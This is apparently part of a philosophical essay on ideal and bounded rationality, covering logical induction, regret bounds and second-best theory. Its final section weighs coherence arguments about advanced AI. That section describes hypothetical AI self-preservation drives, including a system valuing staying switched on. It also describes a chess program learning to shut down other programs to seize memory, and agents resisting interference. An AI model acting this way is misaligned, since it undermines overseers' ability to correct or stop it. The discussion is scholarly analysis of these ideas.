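All of these results concern the worst case. A program that cannot be fast on every network may still be fast on all the networks anyone needs. If fifty variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, exact inference takes a few hundred multiplications, not 10¹⁵. The planning problem in the table also becomes easy if the latest observation contains all the information relevant to the future. The agent then has only ten situations to evaluate at each step, each with 100 combinations of action and next observation, so looking 35 steps ahead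 takes 35,000 operations instead of 10⁷⁰.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) recalls that Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested restricting the environment until exact reasoning was fast enough. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this. The suggestion works when somebody can choose the environment, as in a factory. Elsewhere, an agent can still assume that its environment has a simple structure, but it then maximizes expected utility according to a model that may be wrong. Perfect maximizers therefore exist for many particular classes of problem, but the hardness results make it very unlikely that a single fast program is perfect on all of them.

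### Why coherence demands logical omniscience

The obstacle so far has been time, but a maximizer whose probabilities cover mathematics faces another that no finite amount of time removes. Coherent probabilities obey the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, because every statement implies whatever is mathematically certain. A coherent agent must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

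The betting argument for coherence leads to the same demand. In that argument, an agent with incoherent probabilities will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Someone who gives the claim about π a probability of 10 per cent will accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, a buyer who has calculated it is certain to gain 90 cents. To be safe from such buyers, an agent has to know every logical fact they might know.

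No program can meet this demand for arithmetic. Suppose that a program could calculate, to any accuracy, coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, and that it gave the standard axioms a probability of 1. The following argument leads to a contradiction:

1. List all the sentences, and start an empty collection. At each stage, the probability that everything in the collection is true will be above zero.
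2. Take the next sentence on the list. Calculate the probability that it is true together with the whole collection, and the probability that its negation is. These add up to the collection's probability, so at least one is above zero. Increase the accuracy until one of them clearly is, and add that sentence or negation to the collection.
3. Going through the list in this way puts every sentence or its negation into the collection. Nothing in the collection conflicts with the axioms, because coherence gives zero probability to whatever the axioms refute. By running the procedure far enough, a program can find out whether any given sentence is in the collection.
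4. Write a program D that looks up the sentence "D prints 1". If the sentence is in the collection, D prints 0. Otherwise, D prints 1. (A program can refer to its own text.)
5. The axioms can prove what D prints, because they are strong enough to check any finite calculation. Whichever number D prints, the collection says the opposite, so it conflicts with the axioms after all.

This differs from the uncomputability of AIXI, which considers all computable environments, because here a few axioms about whole numbers are enough to make the task uncomputable. A forum post, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, states the stronger consequence that in any computable probability distribution over assignments of true or false to all the sentences, the logically consistent assignments together have a probability of zero.

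Logical omniscience can also mean certainty of every truth of arithmetic, including those that the axioms cannot prove. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this stronger sense makes a large difference. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two requirements for a logic of induction, that its language be rich enough for science and that its probabilities be in some sense accessible. Probabilities that respect only provability can satisfy a weak version of the second requirement, because a formula of arithmetic can define them, although no program can compute them.

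No formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities of an agent that is certain of every arithmetical truth. If one could, "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does that. Every limit computable quantity can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, so this agent's probabilities are not even limit computable.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this problem. Their 1982 framework requires certainty about all arithmetical truths. They proposed calling an agent's probabilities definable if a formula defines the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, which then determine the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain almost no mathematics, even though arithmetic was included in order to express mathematical hypotheses.

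### Logical induction

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more modest standard, which applies the rules of coherence to what a person knows, not to everything that follows from it. On this view, someone who knows that A implies B must find B at least as probable as A, but someone who has not noticed the implication need not. A real person can meet this standard. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it doesn't determine how to assign probabilities before anyone has found the proof. A person who has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π could be 99 per cent sure that it is a 7 without violating Hacking's rule.

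Garrabrant and colleagues' answer, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Each day a program sets the prices and traders buy and sell, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars by then, and gains another 50 cents every day forever. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit them.

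The paper constructs such prices with an ordinary, though extremely slow, program:

1. The program lists all polynomial-time traders and gives each a budget that limits its losses.
2. It combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the combination.
3. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is always one at which it does neither.

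Continuity also lets the program price a sentence such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today", which would otherwise have no stable price.

On any given day, the prices are incoherent, because the program prices only finitely many sentences and sets the rest to zero, including infinitely many theorems. But the price of each sentence converges. If it swung forever, a trader could exploit the swings by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent, and they give every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence 0. An earlier scheme, in *Inductive Coherence* (2016), also approximates a coherent limit. It builds a complete, consistent set of sentences at random, and at stage n checks only whether the set is consistent enough for that stage.

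Logical inductors can also price claims accurately long before the claims are proved. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. One could prove it for any single input by running the program, but the runs take longer and longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of the claim about the nth input approaches a dollar as n grows, however far the proofs fall behind. If the later digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n likewise approaches 10 cents.

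A logical inductor's price for each sentence passes the three-step test for limits, and the limit system is a coherent distribution over all the sentences. Computable stages can therefore converge to certainty of everything provable, but not to certainty of everything true in arithmetic. Two logical inductors may have different coherent limits, because the theorem does not require them to agree about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

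As with AIXI, nobody can calculate how long the prices take to get close to their limits. Suppose a program could state, for any provable sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price must stay within that margin of a dollar, and could also give days for unprovable sentences. One could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against those days. If the sentence is unprovable, its price settles below a dollar, so it will eventually be outside a margin after the stated day, which never happens with a provable sentence. But no program can decide which sentences are provable, so no program can supply the days.

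Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It is slow, and it makes no decisions. It doesn't even choose which sentences are worth thinking about, which an agent that has to act must do.

### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

Savage raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to calculate the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to take this cost into account. The statistician I. J. Good later gave the name "type II rationality" to maximizing expected utility with the cost of deliberation included.

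An agent that accounts for the time it spends deliberating must also decide what to deliberate about. Suppose that a chess program has time to evaluate only five of the thirty positions it could reach. There are about 17 million sequences of five positions it could evaluate. A type II agent has to find the sequence that leads to the best move, but comparing the sequences takes far more time than evaluating all thirty positions. If it tries to save time by first working out how carefully to compare them, it has another decision to make, and each new level of deliberation takes time that the agent did not account for at the level below.

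Russell and Subramanian conclude that full rationality at this second level is seldom useful, because choosing the best computations is often harder than choosing an action. Simple rules, such as limiting how far ahead a chess program looks, work better in practice. But an agent that follows such a rule ends the regress without showing that it stopped at the right point.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what one optimizes. The designer of an agent chooses neither its actions nor its individual computations, only its program. They call a program bounded-optimal for a given machine and set of environments if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility there. In symbols,

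best program = arg max(l) V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over the programs that fit on machine M, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in environments drawn from E. The definition counts the time a program takes, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

Russell and Subramanian use the example of chess played under tournament rules on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. A perfect maximizer would always play the move that gives it the most expected points. A program could find that move by searching to the end of the game, but it would lose on time. The definition of a perfect maximizer doesn't include the time this search takes. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the perfect player's policy is computable, because some program can eventually work it out, but not feasible, because no program can carry it out on time.

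A bounded-optimal player, by contrast, certainly exists. Eight megabytes are 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs. This number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, and every finite list of scores has a highest one. Deciding how long to think doesn't create a regress either, because a program's score already reflects the time it spends on that decision. If the time is wasted, another program scores higher.

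Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program for simple machines. They consider an automated mail sorter, which must send each letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three methods for reading addresses, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. When the deadline comes, the sorter uses the answer from the best method it has finished.

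| Method | Quality of answer | Running time | Value if run alone | Value alone at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| r₂ | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| r₃ | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

Running the three in order also has a value of 0.25. The sorter has only the first answer if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and the second if it falls later, so the value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5. No other order does better, so several programs are bounded-optimal. On a machine twice as fast, running r₃ alone becomes one of the best programs, and running r₂ alone is no longer optimal. As the machine gets faster still, the best program's value approaches 0.7, the value an agent would achieve if it needed no time to read addresses.

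The example also shows that under bounded optimality there is no longer one standard for all agents, because the best program depends on the machine, the environment and the deadlines. Russell and Subramanian reduce this dependence with a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well as any rival when its machine is faster than the rival's by some constant factor. They can construct programs that have this property whatever the deadlines are.

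Knowing that a best program exists also does not show how to find it. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best chess program for their eight-megabyte computer. Trying every candidate is infeasible, and calculating even one candidate's expected utility requires a probability for each environment it might meet. The designer now has to do the difficult calculation instead of the agent, but can do it in advance.

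Finally, a bounded-optimal program need not choose well in each case, and its definition does not require its choices to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A rule that is quick and usually right can beat a consistent one that is slow. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A perfect maximizer's choices follow from its utilities and probabilities, but predicting a bounded-optimal agent's choices generally requires knowing its program.

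Philosophers disagree about whether a standard of rationality can depend on the agent in this way. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild describes a dispute between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends ideal standards, arguing that there is no principled way to decide which limitations a bounded standard should excuse. Most people would excuse a poor memory, for example, but not a habit of misreading statistics. Thorstad answers that a bounded standard should excuse only the limits of an agent's fixed cognitive architecture. He accepts that what is rational then varies between agents.

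This answer fits bounded optimality well, since the machine is the fixed architecture and the program is everything else, but it fits people less well because nobody can separate architecture from program as clearly in a brain.

Lopez-Wild proposes a compromise that considers only computability. If no computable agent can satisfy a norm, no real agent is obliged to satisfy it. By that standard, nobody has to be coherent about all of arithmetic. But the standard doesn't account for limits on time or memory, so an agent would still be obliged to carry out the 35-step search.

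## Whether nearly ideal agents behave nearly ideally

An agent that cannot finish a 35-step search has to choose by estimating what its options are worth. If agents with good estimates choose almost as well as a perfect expected-utility maximizer, we can learn something about them from the maximizer even though nobody could build it. But a system that is close to a limit system does not always behave like it. The block on a level surface eventually stops unless friction is exactly zero.

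### Errors in a single choice

Suppose that an agent misjudges the value of each option by at most ε and takes the option with the highest estimate. If it takes option a when b is really the best, then

value of a ≥ estimate of a − ε ≥ estimate of b − ε ≥ value of b − 2ε

The agent's regret, meaning the value it loses by not taking the best option, is therefore at most 2ε. For example, someone who misjudges jobs by up to 0.3 might value a job worth 10 at 9.7 and a job worth 9.5 at 9.8. They would then take the second job and lose 0.5. The loss can't exceed 0.6, however many jobs there are. As ε shrinks to zero, so does the regret. For the value of a single choice, then, the perfect maximizer is a benign idealization of agents with good estimates.

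### Errors that build up over time

An agent that makes many choices can repeat the same mistake. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that moves among finitely many states and discounts a payoff n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is below 1. The value of a state is the discounted total that a perfect agent would expect from there on. Their agent knows the payoffs and the effects of its actions, but its estimate of each state's value may be off by ε. At each step it maximizes the immediate payoff plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee prove that it loses at most 2γε/(1−γ):

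1. Take the state in which the agent's expected loss is greatest, and call that loss L.
2. The agent's action there looked at least as good as the best one. Its estimates for the next state are off by at most ε, and it multiplies them by γ. Even if it chose perfectly afterwards, the action would therefore cost it at most 2γε.
3. The agent does not choose perfectly afterwards, but it never loses more than L from the next state on, and γ discounts that loss. So L ≤ 2γε + γL.
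4. Rearranging gives L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 1.98, or 198 times the error. Whether that is a large loss depends on the scale. If each payoff is between 0 and 1, the greatest possible total is 1/(1−γ), or 100, and the agent gives up at most 2 per cent of it. But an error of 0.01 is then only one part in ten thousand of that total. If the error is 1 per cent of the greatest total, the guarantee soon disappears:

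| Discount factor γ | Greatest total | Maximum loss if ε is 0.01 | Maximum loss if ε is 1% of the greatest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 2% of the greatest total |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | no guarantee |

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* suggest that the bound is probably loose, but a simple example comes close to it. An agent in room B earns 1 at every step forever. An agent in room A can move to B, earning 1 on the way, or stay and earn 0.9803. With γ at 0.99, both rooms are worth 100. Suppose the agent estimates the value of A at 100.01 and B at 99.99. Staying in A then seems to be worth 0.9803 + 0.99 × 100.01, or 99.9902, and moving 1 + 0.99 × 99.99, or 99.9901. The agent therefore stays forever, and its discounted total is 98.03 instead of 100, although each mistake loses less than 0.02. If it revised its estimate of room A after looking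 one step ahead, it would leave at once.

This build-up is why Leike and Hutter's approximation of AIXI needs margins that shrink over the agent's life. Unlike that approximation, an agent in a finite, known environment can calculate a limit on its own error. Singh and Yee acknowledge that finding the error ε itself requires knowing the true values, but the agent can look one step further ahead and record the largest resulting change in its estimates, δ. Then ε is at most δ/(1−γ). In the two-room example, δ is 0.0198, so the agent can conclude that its error is at most 1.98. This limit is correct but much higher than the true error, which is 0.01.

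An agent can also have a small loss without coming close to succeeding. Singh and Yee give the example of an agent whose only aim is to reach a goal. If the goal is worth 1 and lies 100 steps away, and γ is 0.9, its discounted value at the start is less than 0.00003, so an agent that never reaches it is almost perfect by the usual measure.

### Choices that switch near a tie

Both bounds limit how much value an agent loses, but not how much its action differs from the ideal one. For example, a factory owner who cares only about profit might have a choice of two processes. One earns 1,000,000 dollars a year and releases 10 tonnes of waste into a river. The other earns 1,000,500 dollars and releases 1,000 tonnes. A perfect profit maximizer uses the dirtier process. An owner who misjudges each profit by 300 dollars may use the cleaner one, which loses only 0.05 per cent of the profit but spares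 the people who live by the river 99 per cent of the pollution.

The highest value among the options is a continuous function of their values. If no option's value changes by more than ε, the highest value changes by at most ε. But near a tie, an arbitrarily small change can switch which option has the highest value, so the choice of option is not continuous. The perfect maximizer is therefore a better guide to how much value a nearly perfect agent obtains, by the agent's own utilities, than to what the agent does or how good the result is by any other standard.

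The agent's choice is still predictable when the best option's value exceeds every other option's by more than 2ε, because errors of at most ε can't change which option ranks first. Near-ties for first place become more likely as the number of options grows. If 1,001 options have values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01, the agent could choose any of the top twenty or so.

### Correcting one of two errors

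So far, we have called an agent nearly ideal when its estimates of value are close to the truth. People may also call an agent nearly ideal because it gets most parts of its reasoning right, but an agent can get closer to the ideal in this sense while its choices get worse.

Suppose that an agent can pay 45 to compete for a prize worth 100, with a 0.5 chance of winning. Competing is worth 50 − 45, or 5. But the agent overrates both its chance and the cost by 20 per cent:

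| Errors corrected | Chance × prize | Cost | Estimated gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 54 | 6 | competes |
| Chance only | 50 | 54 | −4 | declines |
| Cost only | 60 | 45 | 15 | competes |
| Both | 50 | 45 | 5 | competes |

With both errors, the agent chooses correctly. If it corrects only its estimate of the chance, it declines and forgoes an expected gain of 5. Correcting only its estimate of the cost does no harm here, but would if the true cost were 55. With both errors, the agent would then rightly decline, because it would estimate its net gain as 60 − 66, which is below zero. If it corrected only the cost, it would compete at an expected loss of 5. If the agent can't stop overrating costs by 20 per cent, it does best to overrate its chances by 20 per cent too, because the two errors then cancel for every prize and cost.

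This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because correcting the chance makes the estimated gain less accurate even though it makes one of the agent's beliefs more accurate. The estimate is off by 1 with both errors and by 9 after the correction.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general version of this point in 1956 as the theory of second best. According to the theory, if something prevents us from meeting one of the conditions that define an optimum, it may be better to violate the others as well. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, illustrates it with someone whose welfare from a apples, b bananas and c cherries is ab + bc + ca, and whose supplies must satisfy

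a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1

The best mix is about 0.577 apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, which gives a welfare of 1.218. In this mix, the welfare added by a little more of any fruit is proportional to how much of the limited supply it uses. Daoust then adds a second constraint: apples must add twice as much welfare relative to cherries as this condition requires. Bananas and cherries can still meet the condition if their amounts are equal. But keeping them equal gives a welfare of only 1.097, while 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries give 1.108.

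Daoust also distinguishes several meanings of "approximating an ideal", including obtaining nearly as much value as the ideal provides and having as many of its features as possible. If the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100, and nobody comes, baking the cake makes the party more like the ideal but no better. The theory of second best applies when the parts of an ideal affect the result jointly, for instance because they work only together, replace one another or cancel out. Daoust adds that the theorem concerns optimizing at least three continuous quantities under a constraint, and that several philosophers cite it for problems of a different form. The example of the agent with two errors likewise illustrates the theorem's lesson but has a different mathematical form.

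Economists disagree about how much this should discourage gradual improvement. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the best nor the second-best arrangement is achievable, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy in a wide range of circumstances. Lipsey disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

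If an agent's errors about chance and cost are independent and equally likely to go either way, correcting either one makes its estimate of the gain more accurate on average. But if the errors offset each other, correcting only one can make the estimate less accurate. Trial and error could easily produce offsetting errors, because an agent that learns only from how its choices turn out has no reason to correct two mistakes that cancel.

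### Degrees of incoherence

Philosophers have a similar dispute about probabilities. To be coherent, a person must be certain of every logical truth, but as *Settling the Unsettled* notes, most people would give an unproved mathematical theorem a probability of about 0.5. Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that rationality comes in degrees and that becoming less irrational is worthwhile even if some irrationality remains, because it usually makes a person's probabilities more accurate and more useful for making decisions.

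As Konek describes her strategy in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, she starts with something valuable that coherence promotes, such as accuracy. She then looks for a way to measure distance from coherence so that getting closer to coherence brings more of that value.

Konek's example is Joshua, who assigns a probability of 0.2 to a coin landing heads and 0.2 to it landing tails. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't) and add the squares. Joshua's inaccuracy is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, however the coin lands. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. If he moves halfway there, to 0.35 and 0.35, his inaccuracy falls to 0.545, however the coin lands.

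He also becomes harder to exploit. At first a buyer can pay him 40 cents for two tickets, one that pays a dollar on heads and one that pays a dollar on tails, and be sure of gaining 60 cents. That gain falls to 30 cents when his probabilities are halfway to coherence. Staffel shows that incoherent probabilities can always be moved toward coherence in some way that guarantees both improvements.

Moving closer to coherence can make probabilities less accurate. If Joshua changed his probabilities to 0.8 for heads and 0.3 for tails, they would be nearly coherent, but his inaccuracy score would rise to 1.13 if the coin landed tails.

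Even the guaranteed gains can come with a worse decision. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and has to choose between two bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If he decides by his probability for heads, he takes G when it is below 1/3 and F when it is above. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.35 therefore moves him from the better bet to the worse one, although his probabilities become more coherent, more accurate and harder to exploit. He would do better to leave heads at 0.2 and raise tails toward its true chance of 0.8. Raising tails halfway would give him an expected score of 0.41, better than the 0.545 he gets with heads at 0.35, although his actual score would rise to 0.89 if the coin landed heads.

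Konek concludes that being hard to exploit is a poor measure of how well probabilities guide action. He proposes measuring how far the chosen actions fall short of the best ones, averaged over many possible decisions. For beliefs about a statement and its negation, he proves that some small move toward coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and guidance if the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough. He doesn't fully defend this condition, and some pairs of standard measures violate it. The guarantee concerns an average over decisions, so a particular decision can still get worse, as Joshua's did.

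New evidence can undo progress toward coherence. Suppose an agent gives E and not-E a probability of 0.5 each, and gives the combinations of E with another statement, A, these probabilities:

| | E | Not-E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Not-A | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The numbers under E add up to 0.5, as they should, but those under not-E add up to 0.7. If the agent learns E and divides by 0.5, as Bayes' rule prescribes, it gives A and not-A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent. If it learns not-E and does the same, it gives them 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues from effects like this that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents depend too much on luck.

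One response is to look for a better way to update. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule does not cover agents who start out incoherent. By extending a betting argument for that rule, they find a property that an updating plan should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

### Ideals as descriptions and ideals as standards

When a block slides more slowly than the frictionless formula predicts, physicists say the formula is inexact. But defenders of coherence say that a person with incoherent probabilities has made a mistake. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, distinguishes descriptive idealization, which simplifies something in order to study it, from normative idealization, which describes perfect rationality. She argues that the rules for a perfectly rational believer are the real rules, which humans fail to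 follow, and not approximations of more realistic ones.

The two uses need different support. An economist who predicts a market by treating traders as expected-utility maximizers needs evidence that their choices resemble a maximizer's in the respects that matter for the prediction. The switches near a tie could make the prediction wrong. A philosopher who says that people ought to maximize expected utility isn't predicting what they will do, so evidence that they don't maximize wouldn't refute the claim. But advice to become more like a maximizer does depend on its results, and it can be bad advice, as in the case of the agent who corrected only one of two errors.

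Carr defends ideal standards without relying on that advice, and warns that getting closer to the ideal may not always be better. She compares ideals of belief to the rules of a library. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. But if it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because the ranking of outcomes is the same in each, and only the range of outcomes treated as still possible differs. Carr thinks ideal and non-ideal standards of belief are related in the same way. The ideal standard ignores human limits, while the non-ideal one requires the best beliefs possible given those limits.

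This explains how a standard can apply to people who cannot meet it, but it requires a ranking of imperfect beliefs as well as perfect ones. The rules of coherence don't provide that ranking, since they only separate coherent probabilities from incoherent ones. We had to compare Joshua's possible changes of mind by their accuracy or by the value of his bets. The regret bounds similarly rank imperfect maximizers by the value they lose, not by how closely their reasoning resembles a perfect maximizer's.

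*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) raises a related objection to Carr. It argues that philosophers who want robust norms must confirm that results about ideal believers also hold in less ideal settings, which amounts to asking for de-idealization in the theory of rationality. The demand seems reasonable for any claim about what imperfect agents should do, because the cases of Joshua and the agent with two errors show that a rule that suits perfect agents can make imperfect ones choose worse.

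## Arguments from ideal agents to real AI systems, and the measurements

The regret bounds apply to agents that are already close to ideal. Several writers on AI also claim that advanced systems will become nearly ideal, whoever builds them, and they use the perfect expected-utility maximizer to predict what those systems will do. Such a prediction can fail for any of three reasons, and critics have argued for each: the ideal is not well defined, real systems do not approach it, or the predicted property does not follow from being close to it.

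### Drives and money pumps

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro thinks that machines able to improve themselves will approach the ideal on their own. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claims that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove whatever wastes its resources, and inconsistent preferences can waste them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he therefore expects such systems to represent their goals as utility functions and to act in ways that approximate rational economic behaviour.

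Omohundro derives several "drives" from this, including efficiency, self-preservation and the acquisition of resources. By a drive he means a tendency that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Suppose that a system's only goal is to win a chess tournament, and that it has a 0.6 chance of winning if it stays switched on and no chance if it doesn't. If a win is worth 1, staying on has an expected value of 0.6 and being off has an expected value of 0. The same comparison holds for almost any goal that the system can advance by acting, which is why Omohundro denies that harmless goals make a system harmless. His argument assumes that real systems share a great deal with the ideal agent, namely that they rank outcomes in the world and take whatever available action leads to the outcomes they rank highest.

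Critics point out that chess programs have become far better than any human, yet nobody has seen one try to shut down other programs on its computer to free memory for itself. One defender of Omohundro has imagined how a program could learn to do this by accident. It might search so widely early in a game that the computer runs out of memory. If the operating system then closed other programs, the chess program would have more memory for the rest of the game, and training would reinforce the wide early search. Even then, the program behaves as predicted only because its moves happen to affect something outside the game. The axioms of expected utility do not specify which outcomes a system can affect or cares about.

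Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, starts from exploitation instead of self-improvement. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he asks how anyone could know that a sufficiently advanced AI would reason in probabilities, when nobody has seen one. He begins his answer with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent for each improvement. None of these preferences is wrong by itself, but together they form a circle. Starting with onion, this person pays to swap it for mushroom, then mushroom for pineapple, then pineapple for onion, and ends up with the original slice and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The strategy is dominated, because keeping the first slice would certainly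 have been better.

One objection is that every trade gave the person something they preferred. The result counts as a loss only if we assume they would rather have the onion slice and three cents than the onion slice alone. Most agents that use money or energy for anything would meet this condition.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticizes this line of argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, but he also explains clearly how it is supposed to apply to advanced AI. He says that if we could notice a failure of coherence in an agent much more intelligent than us, the agent could notice it too, so we should expect powerful agents to look coherent to us. This claim is more modest than Omohundro's, since it requires only that real systems, like the maximizer, have no exploitable inconsistencies.

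### Whether avoiding exploitation requires a utility function

According to *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), people in AI safety have appealed for about fifteen years to theorems that supposedly show an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive a utility function from their axioms, but they don't prove that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply that step, but Thornley points out that their conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

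The assumption he doubts most concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent. Consider someone who can't compare a week by the sea with a week in the mountains. An indifferent person would change their mind if the week by the sea became ten dollars more expensive. Someone with a real gap in their preferences may still be unable to choose, even though they clearly prefer the cheaper week by the sea to the more expensive one. A money pump could use the gap as follows:

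1. The person holds the cheaper week by the sea. Somebody offers the mountains in exchange, and the person, who has no preference, may accept.
2. Somebody then offers the more expensive week by the sea in exchange for the mountains. The person again has no preference and may accept.
3. The person is back by the sea, with ten dollars less.

The person can avoid the loss by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. They turned down the cheaper week by the sea at step 1, so they refuse the more expensive one at step 2. Following this rule never requires them to act against a preference or to rank the sea against the mountains. They avoid the money pump even though no utility function represents their preferences over holidays.

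Defenders of the coherence argument ask how adopting this rule differs from acquiring a preference for the mountains over the more expensive week by the sea. One difference is that the rule depends on the past. Someone following it who was never offered the cheaper week may still choose either of the other two, whereas someone who had acquired the preference would always choose the mountains. But the rule-follower's choices would still maximize utility if we assigned utilities to whole histories, with a low one for ending up with a holiday worse than one already refused. Thornley's example therefore shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing a utility function over holidays, but it doesn't rule out a utility function over histories.

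The philosopher Adam Bales goes further in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* In a summary of his paper, Harris lists three claims that together would let us predict how advanced AI will behave:

- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximize expected utility.

Bales argues that all of them are false. Avoiding exploitation has a cost, which counts against even the first, the one that may look safest. If an inconsistency costs a system one cent a year, and finding and repairing it requires a dollar's worth of computation, the repair would take a century to pay for itself. Shah allows that an agent may leave a failure alone when fixing it is not worth the trouble. An advanced system could therefore keep many inconsistencies that nobody is in a position to exploit.

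Thornley's objection and Bales's first two are against the claim that pressure to avoid losses would push real systems all the way to becoming ideal maximizers, not against the ideal maximizer itself.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Shah's own objection applies even if that pressure succeeds. Take any policy at all, such as that of a robot that does nothing but spin on the spot. For each history h and action a, define

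U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Over ten steps, the robot collects a utility of 10 by spinning, and any other policy collects at most 9. The robot therefore maximizes its utility perfectly. The same construction works for every other policy, so saying only that an agent maximizes some utility function rules out no behaviour.

Shah explains that most of the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concern lotteries, and we see no lotteries if we know only which action a policy takes after each history and which history results. In such a deterministic case the axioms require only that preferences be transitive, and we can always satisfy them by ranking the history that occurred above all others. The axioms exclude something only if we first decide what the utilities are about. Paying to go round in a circle is a mistake if the utilities concern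 pizza slices, but if they concern histories, the agent may simply like going round in circles.

People who worry about expected-utility maximizers usually have in mind agents that pursue goals in the world and would resist interference. Shah argues that not every maximizer behaves this way. In the three-step test for limits, he denies that the limit system must have the property for which people use it. He argues only against the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directed behaviour. He treats separately the argument that humans are likely to build goal-directed systems on purpose.

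Defenders of the coherence argument reply that they never had utilities like the spinning robot's in mind. Developers often train an AI system by grading its results, and a system that went round in circles would get poor grades, just as evolution works against animals that waste energy running in circles. Training is therefore a good reason to expect goal-directed systems. Coherence adds little to it, since a system trained to produce certain results would probably pursue them even if some of its preferences were inconsistent.

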